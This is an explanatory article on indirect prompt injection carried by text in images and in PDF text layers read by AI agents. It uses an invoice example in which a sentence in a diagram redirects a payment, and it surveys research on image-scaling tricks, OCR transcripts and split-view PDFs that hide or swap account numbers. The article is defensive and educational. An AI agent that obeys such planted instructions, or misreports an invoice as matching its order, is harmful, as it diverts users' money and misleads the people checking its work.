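# Prompt injection through text in images and signed PDFs read by AI agents

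## What is prompt injection through an image or a document?

Prompt injection is an attack in which text from an untrusted source makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The text can be in a web page or an email. If the model accepts images, the text can also be a label in a diagram, a line in a screenshot or a sentence on a scanned page. A person would see these words as part of the image, but a model may follow them as instructions, and could send email or move money if it has permission to do so.

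In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, put prompt injection first in its new list of the main risks in language-model applications, for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). As the title suggests, recorded incidents are fairly few. The ranking reflects what security practitioners think could happen more than it reflects recorded losses.

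### Agents and the context window

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. An agent is a language model that works in steps and can call tools, for example to send email or make a payment. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The user sets a task, and at each turn the model produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text with the name of a function and the values to run it with. The software around the model, often called the harness, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input for the next turn. The loop ends when the model writes its final answer or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

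A model's context window is the input it can process at once, and it contains everything the model has to work with at a given turn. For an agent, this includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, any documents, the results of earlier tool calls and the model's own earlier output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes all of this as a single continuous stream of tokens. Developers add tags to mark the source of each part, and these tags are meant to determine how much authority each part has. The system prompt outranks the user's request, and the model should use tool results as information but never follow instructions in them.

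The tags don't separate instructions from data the way barriers in older software do. In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database engine never interprets the contents as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and has to be trained to distinguish instructions from data. David C concludes that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection as they fixed SQL injection.

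Ye and colleagues tested how much role tags affect the way several models represent text internally. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in the tags for each role and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then placed text written in the style of a user inside the tags for tool output. If the tags determined how the models represented the text, the classifiers would have detected almost no user role. In one model, they rated the passage 87.6% user and 9.3% tool. Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion of roles was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The experiments used only text, so they do not show how a model represents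 words it reads in an image.

Models don't obey every instruction they read. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page that an agent had to summarise, most of the models they tested acted on it in 0–2% of trials, and one small model did so in 26%. They attribute this resistance to the models having learned what typical injections look like, and say the models have not learned to track where text came from. If so, the models would still be vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks.

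A model can follow instructions in a document even when no attacker put them there. Simon Willison, an independent developer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, gives an example in his series of posts, *Prompt injection* (2025). Somebody built a chatbot that answered questions using the documentation for Willison's software. When someone asked it about the meaning of life, it replied in the character of a gerbil. Its search step had retrieved release notes containing a sample command that told a model to play a witty gerbil, and the chatbot's model followed that instruction.

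### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types text that overrides the developer's instructions. Willison's standard example is a translation app that adds whatever the user types to the end of a request to translate it into French. If the user types a request for pirate talk, the app responds in pirate talk. The attacker is manipulating their own session, and often the worst result is embarrassment for the developer.

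In indirect prompt injection, the variety that matters for agents, an attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads while doing a task for somebody else. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), pointing out that everyone had until then assumed the user wrote the prompt. Once an application fetches web pages or emails and feeds them to the model, a stranger can write part of the prompt without direct access to the application. They compared processing such content to running arbitrary code. They showed that the attack worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. They also expected attackers to hide prompts in images, which the newly announced GPT-4 could accept, and they constructed an example.

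Later catalogues routinely include injection through images. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* describes a scenario in which an attacker embeds a malicious prompt in an image that accompanies harmless text. *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) lists image-based injection as a separate category from direct and indirect injection. These categories overlap, because "direct" and "indirect" describe who wrote the prompt and "image-based" describes the medium, so an image can carry an injection of either kind.

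Usage also varies for files that the user uploads. Zhang and colleagues call an instruction in such a file direct, because the user supplied the file, and reserve "indirect" for content that the agent fetches with a tool. Greshake and colleagues, however, count it as indirect injection when an attacker tricks a user into pasting text copied from the attacker's website. Their definition suits documents better. A clerk who uploads a supplier's invoice did not write it, may not have read it closely, and is the one an attack would harm. If the supplier slipped an instruction into the invoice, it is an indirect injection whether the clerk attached the file or the agent found it in a mailbox.

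### An invoice with a sentence in its diagram

Suppose a company uses an agent to check suppliers' invoices. The agent can open files from a mailbox, look up purchase orders and make payments, and a clerk has told it to pay every invoice that matches an order. One invoice is a PDF with a diagram of the delivered equipment. Somebody has written a sentence among the part labels, asking the agent to send the money to a different bank account. Several things have to happen before the company loses any money.

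1. The agent has to open the file. This is hardly a mistake, since invoices come from outsiders and an agent that refused outsiders' files would be no use for the job. But from here on a stranger's words are on their way to a system that can pay.
2. The ingestion stack, the software that turns a file into input for the model, has to deliver the diagram as a picture to a model that accepts pictures, at a size where the words stay legible. If it passes on only the characters that it can extract from the PDF, and nothing transcribes the picture along the way, the sentence never arrives.
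3. The model has to act on the sentence as an instruction. It now sits in the context window along with the clerk's request. A sound response would be to treat it as part of the invoice's contents, and ideally to tell the clerk that the diagram contains an odd request about payment.
4. The model then writes a call to the payment tool with the attacker's account number in it, and the harness has to run the call as it stands. Ordinary software could still stop the money at this point, for example by comparing the account number with the one on file for the supplier, or by holding the payment until the clerk approves it.
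5. The payment has to clear before anybody notices.

The model's only failure is misreading the sentence as an order. The rest depends on how people built the system and what they allowed it to do. Willison says that how bad an attack can be depends entirely on what the application can do. David C advises designers to assume that an attack could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the tools.

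Meta published a similar rule of thumb in October 2025. Under the rule, until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. Willison likes the rule but objected that an agent that processes untrustworthy input and can change things can do damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that access to any sensitive system counts under the rule, whether or not the system is private. On that reading, the invoice agent has all three properties, because it reads strangers' files, has access to the company's money and can send it out.

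The invoice could still cause harm if the agent had no payment tool. The attacker could instead use the sentence in the diagram to tell the agent to report that the invoice matches its order, and the clerk might then pay it by hand without checking. Greshake and colleagues list this kind of manipulated summary among the threats, and they worry about it partly because models write in a confident tone that people tend to trust.

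### What an image-borne instruction is not

The sentence in the diagram is an image-borne instruction, which is an instruction given to the model as readable words in the pixels of an image. People often group such instructions with other attacks that need different remedies.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get output that the model's developer has trained it to refuse, such as a recipe for a weapon. In the invoice case, the user is the victim, and a model would not normally refuse the injected request, because making payments is the agent's job. Willison therefore warns against buying a product trained on jailbreaks as protection against injection, since it may block the weapon recipe but let through a request to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger. Jailbreaks and injection do overlap in practice, because jailbreak techniques can also break defences against injection.

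An attacker can also use an image without any words to attack a model. Small, computed changes to a photograph's pixel values can push the model towards a chosen output. A person still sees an ordinary photograph, and software that looks for text finds none. Computing such a perturbation generally takes technical skill and access to the target model or a similar one. Writing a sentence into a diagram takes neither, and Greshake and colleagues thought attackers had a practical reason to prefer prompt injection to older attacks on machine learning because it costs little and requires little skill. Text too faint for a hurried reader to spot still counts as an image-borne instruction.

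A PDF can have a text layer, the characters that software can extract from the file, which may differ from what the page shows. A person looking at the page may not see an instruction hidden in this layer, but it reaches the model as ordinary text. Even a text-only model, which has no component for images, is therefore exposed to it. David C's example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV to win an interview would often work this way.

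### When an instruction in a picture is legitimate

An instruction inside an image is not always an attack. Suppose a user gives an agent a deployment diagram, which shows how a team puts new software into service, and asks it to carry out the steps. If one box reads "notify the release manager before step 3", that instruction is part of the user's task.

If a colleague drew the diagram for this purpose, the agent should send the notification. The instruction arrived in an image and the user did not write it, but the user asked the agent to follow it. An agent that strictly applied the usual rule for tool results, which is to use them but never obey them, could not do the task. A filter that removed every command from incoming images would also stop the deployment from working.

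Suppose the user asks only for a summary of the same diagram. The agent should mention the notification but not send it. If the agent does send it, that is a mistake but not an attack, because nobody meant any harm. As in the gerbil example, the model has acted on a sentence it was supposed to describe.

The case is hardest when the user asks the agent to carry out the diagram, but an outsider with access to the shared folder has added the box. The outsider might want early warning of the release and have arranged to receive the release manager's messages. This is prompt injection because the user wanted the agent to follow the team's diagram, not a stranger's addition. Yet the image may be identical to one that a colleague drew in good faith, in which case the agent can't tell which one it has, however well it reads images. Ye and colleagues make the general point with the example of a money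 transfer request, which is routine from a manager but could be a disaster from a stranger.

Whether the box is content to act on or an attack therefore depends on who wrote it and what the user authorised, and the agent has to learn both from somewhere other than the drawing. David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. An outsider who could not have asked for the notification in person gains the use of the agent's access by writing the request in a box, while a colleague who could have asked gains nothing improper.

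Authorisation has limits even when the author is genuine. A user who tells an agent to "carry out this diagram" has agreed to the deployment steps it shows. If another box contained an instruction to email the team's passwords to an outside address, the user's request would not plausibly cover it, whoever drew the box, and the agent should stop and ask.

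## How does text in an image reach a vision model, and why not a text-only model?

The sentence in the invoice's diagram can affect the agent only if it gets into the model's context window. A language model works on tokens, but a picture is a grid of pixels. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, has extra components that convert the pixels into a form it can process alongside words. A text-only model lacks those components, so nobody can attack it through a picture unless the software around it extracts the picture's text and adds it to the context window, which can easily happen without anyone noticing.

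### From pixels to tokens

Software first shrinks the image if it is larger than the model accepts, then divides it into small squares called patches. At this stage a patch is just numbers, three colour values for each pixel, so a patch of 28 by 28 pixels has 2,352 numbers.

A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, converts patches of the image into vectors (lists of numbers that represent what the patches show). A projection step then gives these vectors the same length as the language model's text token vectors. In Meta's Llama 4, according to NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI*, the text input has placeholders where the image belongs, the software replaces them with the image's vectors, and the language model processes the whole sequence together from its earliest layers.

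Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, put this into a formula. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

output = D( E(text) ∥ V(image) )

E converts the text's tokens into vectors, and V is the encoder and the projection. The two bars join the resulting lists of vectors end to end, and D is the language model, which generates its output from the joined list. D has a single input, so the clerk's request and the sentence in the diagram can both influence every token it writes.

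A vision model doesn't necessarily represent a drawn word the same way as a typed one. NVIDIA suggests that in models such as Llama 4, an image patch showing the word "STOP" on a sign would lie close to the text token "STOP" in the model's internal space, but it gives no measurement. Bagdasaryan and colleagues described the opposite for the models of 2023. The image encoder and the text embeddings in those models came from different sources and had not been trained to match, and no image produced vectors close to those of a given piece of text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* that in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a typed command acts through its own tokens, while the encoder spreads a drawn one over tokens across the whole page. A drawn command therefore reaches the model in a different form, and there is no reason to assume that the model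 will obey it exactly as often as a typed one.

### The arithmetic for one page

Anthropic's *Vision*, its developer guide to sending images to Claude models, gives the patch size as 28 by 28 pixels and calls each patch a visual token. The number of visual tokens in an image is its width divided by 28, rounded up, times its height divided by 28, rounded up.

Take a page of 1,092 by 1,512 pixels, which is roughly an A4 sheet scanned at 130 dots per inch:

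- 1,092 ÷ 28 = 39 patches across
- 1,512 ÷ 28 = 54 patches down
- 39 × 54 = 2,106 visual tokens

At this scale, a patch is about as wide as three letters of ordinary 11-point type. A 60-character sentence would cover about 20 patches, or 40 if it straddled two rows, which is one or two per cent of the page.

Claude models from 4.7 onwards process the page at full size, with all 2,106 visual tokens, because they accept up to 4,784 tokens per image and up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side. Older models accept up to 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels. The page's longer side is within that limit, but its token count is not, so Anthropic's software shrinks it. By the rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the page comes out at 930 by 1,288 pixels. The software then pads the right and bottom edges to fill whole patches, giving 34 × 46 = 1,564 visual tokens. Each letter loses about 15%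 of its height and width. Body text would still be easily legible, but very fine print might not be.

Other companies divide images differently. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* counts an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels as 32 × 32 patches, so each patch is 32 pixels wide. According to Google's *Vision understanding*, developers using its Gemma 4 models choose a budget of 70 to 1,120 visual tokens for each image. With 70 tokens for the page above, each token would represent an area of about 150 by 150 pixels, and small type would probably be illegible. The same sentence in the same file may therefore be legible to one model but not another, or legible to a model only at some settings.

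### When the model's image is not the one a person checked

Resizing usually only loses detail, though Anthropic warns developers that this can make text less legible. In an example from OpenAI, resizing reduces an image of 6,000 by 6,000 pixels from 35,344 patches to 2,500, which works out to about 1,600 pixels on each side. A label 40 pixels high in the original would be about 11 pixels high when the model received it, so a clerk who zoomed in on the original could read small print that the model could not.

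Shrinking an image can also make hidden text appear. The software calculates each new pixel from one or more of the old ones, and the result can differ from what a person would see by stepping back from the original. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that looked harmless at full size but showed readable instructions once a product had shrunk them. The security firm got this to work on several products, most of them built on Google's Gemini models. In one, Vertex AI Studio, the interface kept showing the full-size original, so even a careful user would not have seen the version the model received.

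Hiding text so that it appears only when a product shrinks the image takes much more work than writing a sentence into a diagram. Products shrink images by different methods, and Trail of Bits had to work out each product's method before it could prepare an image. But the technique removes a safeguard that people might otherwise rely on, which is having someone look at the picture first. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them or, failing that, showing users the image that the model will receive.

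Anthropic lets developers choose to get an error instead of having an image silently shrunk. The setting is meant to keep click positions and other coordinates accurate, but it also means that any image that passes has kept its original size. It doesn't cover PDF pages. Anthropic's servers convert those into images at dimensions the developer doesn't control, so nobody at the company with the invoice can be sure of having seen exactly the image the model received.

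### Why models read words in pictures

Instructions in images work only if models can read the text, and developers and their customers want models that can. Anthropic lists extracting data from forms, parsing charts and locating buttons on a screen among the uses of its models. An agent that operates a computer through screenshots has to find the word "Submit" before it can click on it, and an expenses agent has to be able to read receipts.

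A model can also learn to read as a by-product of learning what pictures show, without anyone intending it. In January 2021, OpenAI announced CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model "was learning to read". A developer who wanted a vision model that could not read would probably have to take deliberate steps to prevent it from learning.

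Reading text matters more for diagrams than for photographs. A model can describe a photograph of a forklift without reading the plate on its side, but it can't do much with a flowchart unless it reads the boxes. In *When Can Text Replace Vision?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about flowcharts, such as which nodes come directly after a given one. To answer, a model has to read labels, including some irrelevant ones, until it finds the right box, then follow the arrows out of it and read the labels at the other end.

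An injected sentence is also less noticeable in a diagram. Flowchart boxes often contain commands, such as "notify the release manager", so one more command in the same typeface looks like part of the drawing. A line about bank details printed across a photograph would look odd to almost anyone. People tend to take in the shape of a diagram and read only the boxes they need, whereas a model answering questions about the diagram receives all the labels at once. These points explain why an attacker might choose a diagram and why a reviewer might miss the injected text, but they don't show that models obey labels more readily than other text.

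### From a mislabelled apple to injected instructions

The first well-known attacks with words in pictures made a model called CLIP misidentify objects. Goh and colleagues found that some individual neurons in CLIP responded to an idea in whatever form it appeared. One responded to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responded to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. When they put dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder reported that CLIP also mistook an apple for an iPod when a handwritten note on it read "iPod". OpenAI called these typographic attacks and pointed out that they required only pen and paper.

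CLIP made this mistake partly because people had it choose the best match from a list of labels that didn't include "an apple with a note on it." More carefully worded labels made such errors much less common, so CLIP had apparently detected the apple as well as the note.

CLIP only matched pictures with labels, so it could not have obeyed an instruction written on the note. For a model to act on a sentence in a picture, the image encoder has to pass its output to a language model. LLaVA, an open-source model released in 2023, did this by connecting a CLIP encoder to a chatbot. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to inject instructions into LLaVA and a similar model, PandaGPT, which also accepted sound.

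They first added the instruction to the image as text, as Greshake and colleagues had done in their example, but this didn't work on either model. They thought it might work on models trained to read text in images, which these two were not. PandaGPT was also limited by its encoder, which compressed a whole image into one vector, the size of a single text token, so the page that takes up 2,106 visual tokens in Claude would have had to fit into one.

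The researchers instead used computed pixel changes, which contain no readable words, and altered audio recordings in the same way. They needed access to the model's internal weights. They gave a few proof-of-concept examples and reported no success rates.

Two of their observations still apply to readable text. First, an attacker can reach a chatbot that has no internet connection, because a user may save a picture from an email and ask the chatbot about it. Second, in an attack they called dialog poisoning, the altered image made the model state the attacker's instruction in its first reply. The reply stayed in the conversation history, and the model kept following the instruction in later turns. By then the instruction was ordinary text in the context window and no longer depended on the image. The user could see the instruction in the reply, so the attack was easy to notice, but a program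 that passed the reply to another model might not detect it.

Writing a command as text in an image has since become practical, because developers have trained newer models to read. NVIDIA's security testers have also shown that some models can work out a command from a row of pictures with no words, as people do with a rebus.

### The argument that a text-only model is safe from pictures

Suppose the company tries to avoid all this by running its invoice agent on a text-only model. Here is the argument that the sentence in the diagram can no longer do harm.

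1. A language model's output depends only on the tokens in its context window, apart from the random choices it makes when picking among likely next tokens.
2. A text-only model has no encoder for images. An image can therefore affect its tokens only if other software puts text derived from the image into the context window.
3. The system discards the image. No software puts any text into the context window that depends on what the image shows.
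4. Therefore the output is the same whatever words the image contains. (With random choices, the probability of each possible output is the same.)

The formula no longer includes V(image), leaving only D( E(text) ). The model therefore receives the same input even if the diagram is replaced with one that contains a different sentence or no sentence.

If the premises are true, they give a better guarantee than any filter or training can, because it holds for every wording and against an attacker with unlimited time. There is no success rate to measure. The first two premises describe the model, and they are true of any text-only model more or less by definition. The third is less secure because it describes the system around the model, and a developer can make it false overnight by adding a feature, without changing the model. Knowing that an agent runs on a text-only model therefore establishes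 only the first two premises.

For an agent, the third premise also has to hold at every turn. The harness might drop the picture when the clerk uploads the invoice, but the agent might then call a tool that opens the same file, runs OCR on it and returns the text.

A developer can test whether text in an image reaches the model by running two copies of a document that differ only in one harmless word inside a picture, then comparing everything the harness sends to the model. If the inputs differ, the image is getting through in some form. This is more reliable than asking the model what the picture says, since the model may receive the word and not mention it. If the inputs match for one type of file, they may still differ for another, because ingestion software often treats photographs, scans and web pages differently.

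### How the words can cross over as text

Developers have good reason to break the third premise, because discarding images makes a system less useful. A scanned invoice is only an image, so an agent that ignored it would have nothing to check. Developers therefore add a converter that turns the image into text. The input becomes the original text plus c(image), where c(image) is the text the converter produces, so the image affects the output again.

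The most common converter is optical character recognition (OCR), software that identifies the characters in an image and writes them out. According to NVIDIA, early prompt injections through images often exploited systems that worked this way. OCR ignores what the words mean, so it copies an instruction just as it copies a part number. It may also remove context. In a plain transcript, a sentence from a box in a drawing of a machine becomes another line of text, and the model has no sign that it came from a drawing unless the software marks the source of each line.

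A separate vision model can also convert the image by describing it in words for the text-only model. In *SeeingEye*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a system to answer questions about pictures. A small vision-language model looks at the image, uses OCR and cropping tools, and writes a structured description. A text-only model reasons from the description and can ask for more detail, for up to three rounds. In one example, the first description mentions only a church building. After a closer look, the vision model adds that a poster on the wall shows a person holding a dove.

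The combination of an image-describing model and a text-only model scored 60.78% on a test of college-level questions with images. The two models had 11 billion parameters in total, while a single vision model with 32 billion scored 51.56%. Results like these give developers a reason to put text-only models behind a describing model, and users may not know that the image is being described. The researchers didn't study attacks, but an injected sentence could affect either model in this design. The describing model might follow the sentence and write a false description, or it might copy the sentence accurately into its description, and the text-only model might then act on it.

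A poor text description of an image offers little protection against prompt injection. In the flowchart study, a vision model converted each of 240 public charts into structured text without knowing what questions would follow. A model working from that text answered 22.8% of 720 questions correctly, compared with 87.1% when it worked from the charts' source data. That gap overstates how much the conversion lost, because the source data contained some relations that the images didn't show, but the conversion evidently still lost a lot. The questions required an accurate record of which box led to which, whereas an injected instruction can get through if only its own words survive, and those may all be in one label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not test injections, but a conversion could be useless for reasoning about a chart and still reproduce every word in one box.

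A text-only model may receive an image's caption or alt text (the description that a web page supplies for readers who can't see the image). If software generates the caption from the picture, words in the picture can reach the model through it. If a person wrote the caption, it doesn't depend on the pixels, so changing the words in the picture doesn't change what the model receives. An attacker who supplies the page can still put the same words in the alt text, though whether they reach the model depends on the software. Anthropic says that Claude receives no metadata from the images passed to it, but a browsing tool may well extract a page's alt text and pass it on as part of the page.

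### What happened when OCR text replaced the page image

Liu and colleagues measured how much difference the conversion makes. They took documents from a question-answering benchmark and added a command unrelated to the question. Some commands were to append a marker to the answer, and others were to put the answer and a marker into a set format. They then gave Qwen3-VL-8B each document as the original text, as page images, and as text extracted from those images by OCR software. The comparison covers the 89 documents that they could score in all three forms.

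| What the model received | Share of cases in which it carried out the injected command |
|---|---|
| Original text | 70.96% |
| OCR transcript of the page image | 41.80% |
| Page image | 1.11% |

Given only a transcript of the page, Qwen3-VL-8B carried out the command almost 40 times as often as when it was given the image. Qwen3-VL-8B is a vision-language model, so this didn't test a text-only model directly, but the transcript is the kind of input a text-only model would get from OCR. A company that replaced its vision model with OCR and a text-only model to prevent injection through images could become more vulnerable to injected commands.

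OCR errors explain only a little of the gap between the transcript and the original text. When the researchers corrected the errors within the injected command, the model reproduced the marker exactly 14.44 percentage points more often, but it carried out the command only 3.33 points more often, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. About 26 points of the gap remain unexplained. A few misread letters did not stop the model from recognising and following a command.

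The 1.11% warrants more caution than the 41.80% because it comes from one small model and two mild commands. When the page image contained a command to replace the answer altogether, the same model complied in 77.96% of cases, so the low figure doesn't show that page images are safe. The transcript result supports only the narrower claim that turning a picture into text can restore much of an instruction's effect.

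### What "not exposed" covers

A text-only model is not exposed to words in an image's pixels as long as nothing in the system converts those pixels to text for it during the task. Under that condition, nothing in the pixels can alter the model's input, including faint text, text that appears only after resizing, and computed changes that contain no words.

The protection depends on the system around the model, so the same model can be protected in one product and exposed in another. An agent that never receives the diagram can't be misled by it, but it also can't check the delivered equipment against the diagram or notice a genuine warning in it.

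A text-only model protects an agent only from text in pictures. The agent still reads emails, web pages, tool results and the text layer of a PDF. If the supplier moves the sentence from the diagram to the payment terms underneath, the text-only invoice agent will receive it word for word.

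## What does an agent receive when it opens a PDF?

A model can receive the text of a PDF, such as the supplier's invoice, as pixels, as characters or as both. The characters can differ from what the clerk sees on the page. The ingestion stack determines which text reaches the model, and users normally never see its output.

### One page, two readings

A PDF describes each page as a series of drawing commands. A command that draws a line of text gives a font, a position and a string of numeric codes. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, explain that software can read those codes in two independent ways.

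A renderer, such as the viewer on the clerk's screen, looks up each code in the font and draws the matching shape, called a glyph. It can do this without information about which letter the glyph represents. The finished picture is called the page image.

An extractor recovers characters for search and copying, and ignores the shapes of the glyphs. It looks in the font for a table that maps each code to a character. If the font has no such table, the extractor tries to infer the character from the glyph's name. If that fails, it uses the code itself as a character number. A file can also attach replacement text to part of a page, and some extractors return that text instead. The recovered characters are called the text layer, but the file doesn't contain one finished layer of text, and two extractors can recover different text from the same page.

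ISO 32000, the standard that defines the PDF format, doesn't require the page image and the text layer to agree. Liu and Ming don't regard this as a flaw, because the separation has good uses. A font may draw "fi" as a single glyph, and a table that maps glyphs to characters lets a search for "finance" still find the word. Replacement text helps blind people who use screen readers. OCR software often adds invisible characters to a scanned page to make it searchable. The standard wasn't written for language models, and for most of the format's history a mismatch caused little worse than a garbled copy and paste. When an agent pays invoices, a mismatch can lead it to read a different account number from the one a clerk sees on the page. Both readings come from the same bytes, so a digital signature covers both and doesn't show whether they agree.

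### Three kinds of ingestion

An ingestion stack can give the model the text layer, the page images or both. Whether the extracted text includes the labels in the invoice's diagram depends partly on how the supplier made the diagram. If the supplier pasted it in as a picture, its labels exist only as pixels. If a drawing program wrote it into the PDF as lines and type, the labels are ordinary PDF text, and an extractor will collect them along with the payment terms. The two versions can look identical on screen. In the table, the diagram is a pasted picture and the stack doesn't use OCR.

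| Where the words are | Text layer only | Page images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible type, such as the payment terms | Arrive as text | Arrive as pixels | Arrive both ways |
| Inside a picture on the page | Don't arrive | Arrive as pixels | Arrive as pixels |
| In the text layer but not visible on the page | Arrive as text | Don't arrive | Arrive as text |

A system that uses only page images gives the model roughly what the clerk can see, apart from the effects of resizing and text too faint for a person to notice. With either of the other two systems, the model can receive words that a person wouldn't find even by studying every page on screen.

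Sending both the text layer and the page image exposes the model to all three carriers. Developers still have a reason to send both, because the text layer usually gives exact digits that a small image might blur, and the image preserves the layout and diagrams.

Some services turn pages into images and then convert the images to text. OpenRouter, which forwards developers' requests to many companies' models, offers OCR for PDFs. If the chosen model can't accept images, OpenRouter drops any pictures the OCR software extracted and sends only the text. OCR that worked purely from the page image would miss invisible characters but would pass on visible words as text, and Qwen3-VL-8B followed an injected command far more often when it arrived as text. A label inside the diagram would reach the model as text only if the OCR software transcribed the diagram instead of extracting it as a picture.

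### What the providers' documentation describes

When a developer submits a PDF through an API, the interface that other software uses to call a model, current vision models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive both the text and images of the pages. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, its system converts each page into an image and supplies it with the extracted text. The text typically takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens a page, and the image uses additional tokens.

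OpenAI's *File inputs* describes much the same process. Developers can choose low or high detail for the page images, but the model gets the same text either way. A developer who picks low detail to save money might make the diagram's small print illegible but would still pass on every invisible character.

Google's Gemini models have long read PDF pages as images. Starting with Gemini 3, Google also extracts the text embedded in the file and gives it to the model, according to its *Document understanding*. Google doesn't charge for those tokens, so a developer can't tell from the bill that a one-page invoice contained several pages of hidden text. Google Cloud's *Document understanding* recommends PDFs with real text over scans for text-heavy documents such as contracts. This is sensible advice for accuracy, but a text layer can contain hidden text.

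OpenAI's API extracts only the text from Word and PowerPoint files, leaving out embedded pictures. OpenAI advises developers who need the charts and diagrams to convert the file to PDF. If the supplier had sent the invoice as a Word document, the sentence in the picture would not have reached the model unless the office had converted the file to PDF first.

The companies' consumer products have their own rules. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, the Claude app analyses text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. Claude would therefore receive the sentence in the diagram from a 100-page PDF but not from a 101-page one, while it could receive hidden text from either.

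ChatGPT can analyse both text and images in a PDF that a user attaches to a chat, according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*. It handles PDFs saved as project files differently and may not include their images. As recently as June 2026, visual reading of PDFs was limited to the Enterprise plan, according to OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ*. On every other plan, ChatGPT extracted the text and discarded the images. A company that checked its exposure that month would have had to check again after OpenAI changed this.

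A setting with an unrelated name can also determine what a model receives from a PDF. In May 2026, Anthropic warned developers using one of Amazon Bedrock's interfaces to Claude that they had to turn on citations for Claude to see the pages. With citations off, Claude received only extracted text. A developer who turned on citations to make answers easier to check would also have exposed Claude to text in images.

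### Split-view PDFs

Liu and Ming use the term "split-view PDF" for a file whose extracted text differs in meaning from what its page shows. To define the property that such a file breaks, they let V(D) be the set of claims a person can see in document D and X_e(D) be the set of claims in the text that extractor e produces from D.

- Extraction is sound if X_e(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
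- Extraction is complete if X_e(D) omits nothing in V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of the task.

A claim is material if it would change the summary or answer the user wants. A misplaced page number would rarely matter, but a second account number in the extracted text would make the extraction unsound. If the extractor missed a line on the page saying that the invoice replaced an earlier one, the extraction would be incomplete, and the company might pay twice.

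Liu and Ming looked for ways to make a PDF's extracted text differ from its visible page. Starting from a machine-readable model of the PDF specification, they had a language model propose places where a renderer and an extractor might disagree, then tested these guesses with generated files. Of 532 groups of test files, 72 made open-source PDF programs extract different text from one another. Liu and Ming merged those with a common cause and kept only cases where the visible page stayed stable, which left 25 mechanisms they call extraction gaps. They found no direct counterpart for 14 of these in earlier work on attacking language models through PDFs, and they don't claim the list is complete.

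The gaps fall into four families. In a semantic override (three gaps), the file maps the visible shapes to the wrong characters. The clerk sees the supplier's account number and the extractor returns somebody else's, although nothing on the page is hidden. In hidden semantic injection (11 gaps), the extractor returns text that a person can't see, for example because it matches the background or another object covers it. The hidden text in the CV of David C's job applicant is an example.

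A reading-order split (three gaps) uses only visible words, but the file stores them in a different order from the one a person would follow. An extractor that keeps the stored order might attach the amounts in a two-column table to the wrong suppliers. A font-decoding split (eight gaps) relies on unusual or incomplete font data. The viewer still draws the right shapes, but extractors have to guess the characters, and their guesses differ. They often return a scrambled code or garbled characters, and sometimes they fail altogether. Overrides and hidden text are the more obvious ways to inject a prompt, since they can deliver a whole sentence of the attacker's choosing. Reading-order and font-decoding splits seem better suited to corrupting a name or a number.

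### Tests on 16 processing stacks and seven services

Liu and Ming first ran one small test file for each gap through 16 PDF processing stacks. Ten of these could both draw a page and extract its text, so they could compare the text each stack extracted with the page it drew. The other six only extracted text for other software to use. Every gap worked on at least one stack, and no stack was free of them.

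Adobe Acrobat did best, diverging on 9 of the 25 gaps. Pdfium, the PDF engine in Google's Chrome browser, diverged on 22. Acrobat's result looks slightly better than it should because its text export failed on several of the font-decoding files, and the researchers counted failures as neither agreement nor divergence. Among the text-only tools, the number of divergences ranged from 10 for LlamaParse, a commercial tool built for language models, to 20 for PyPDF, a widely used Python library.

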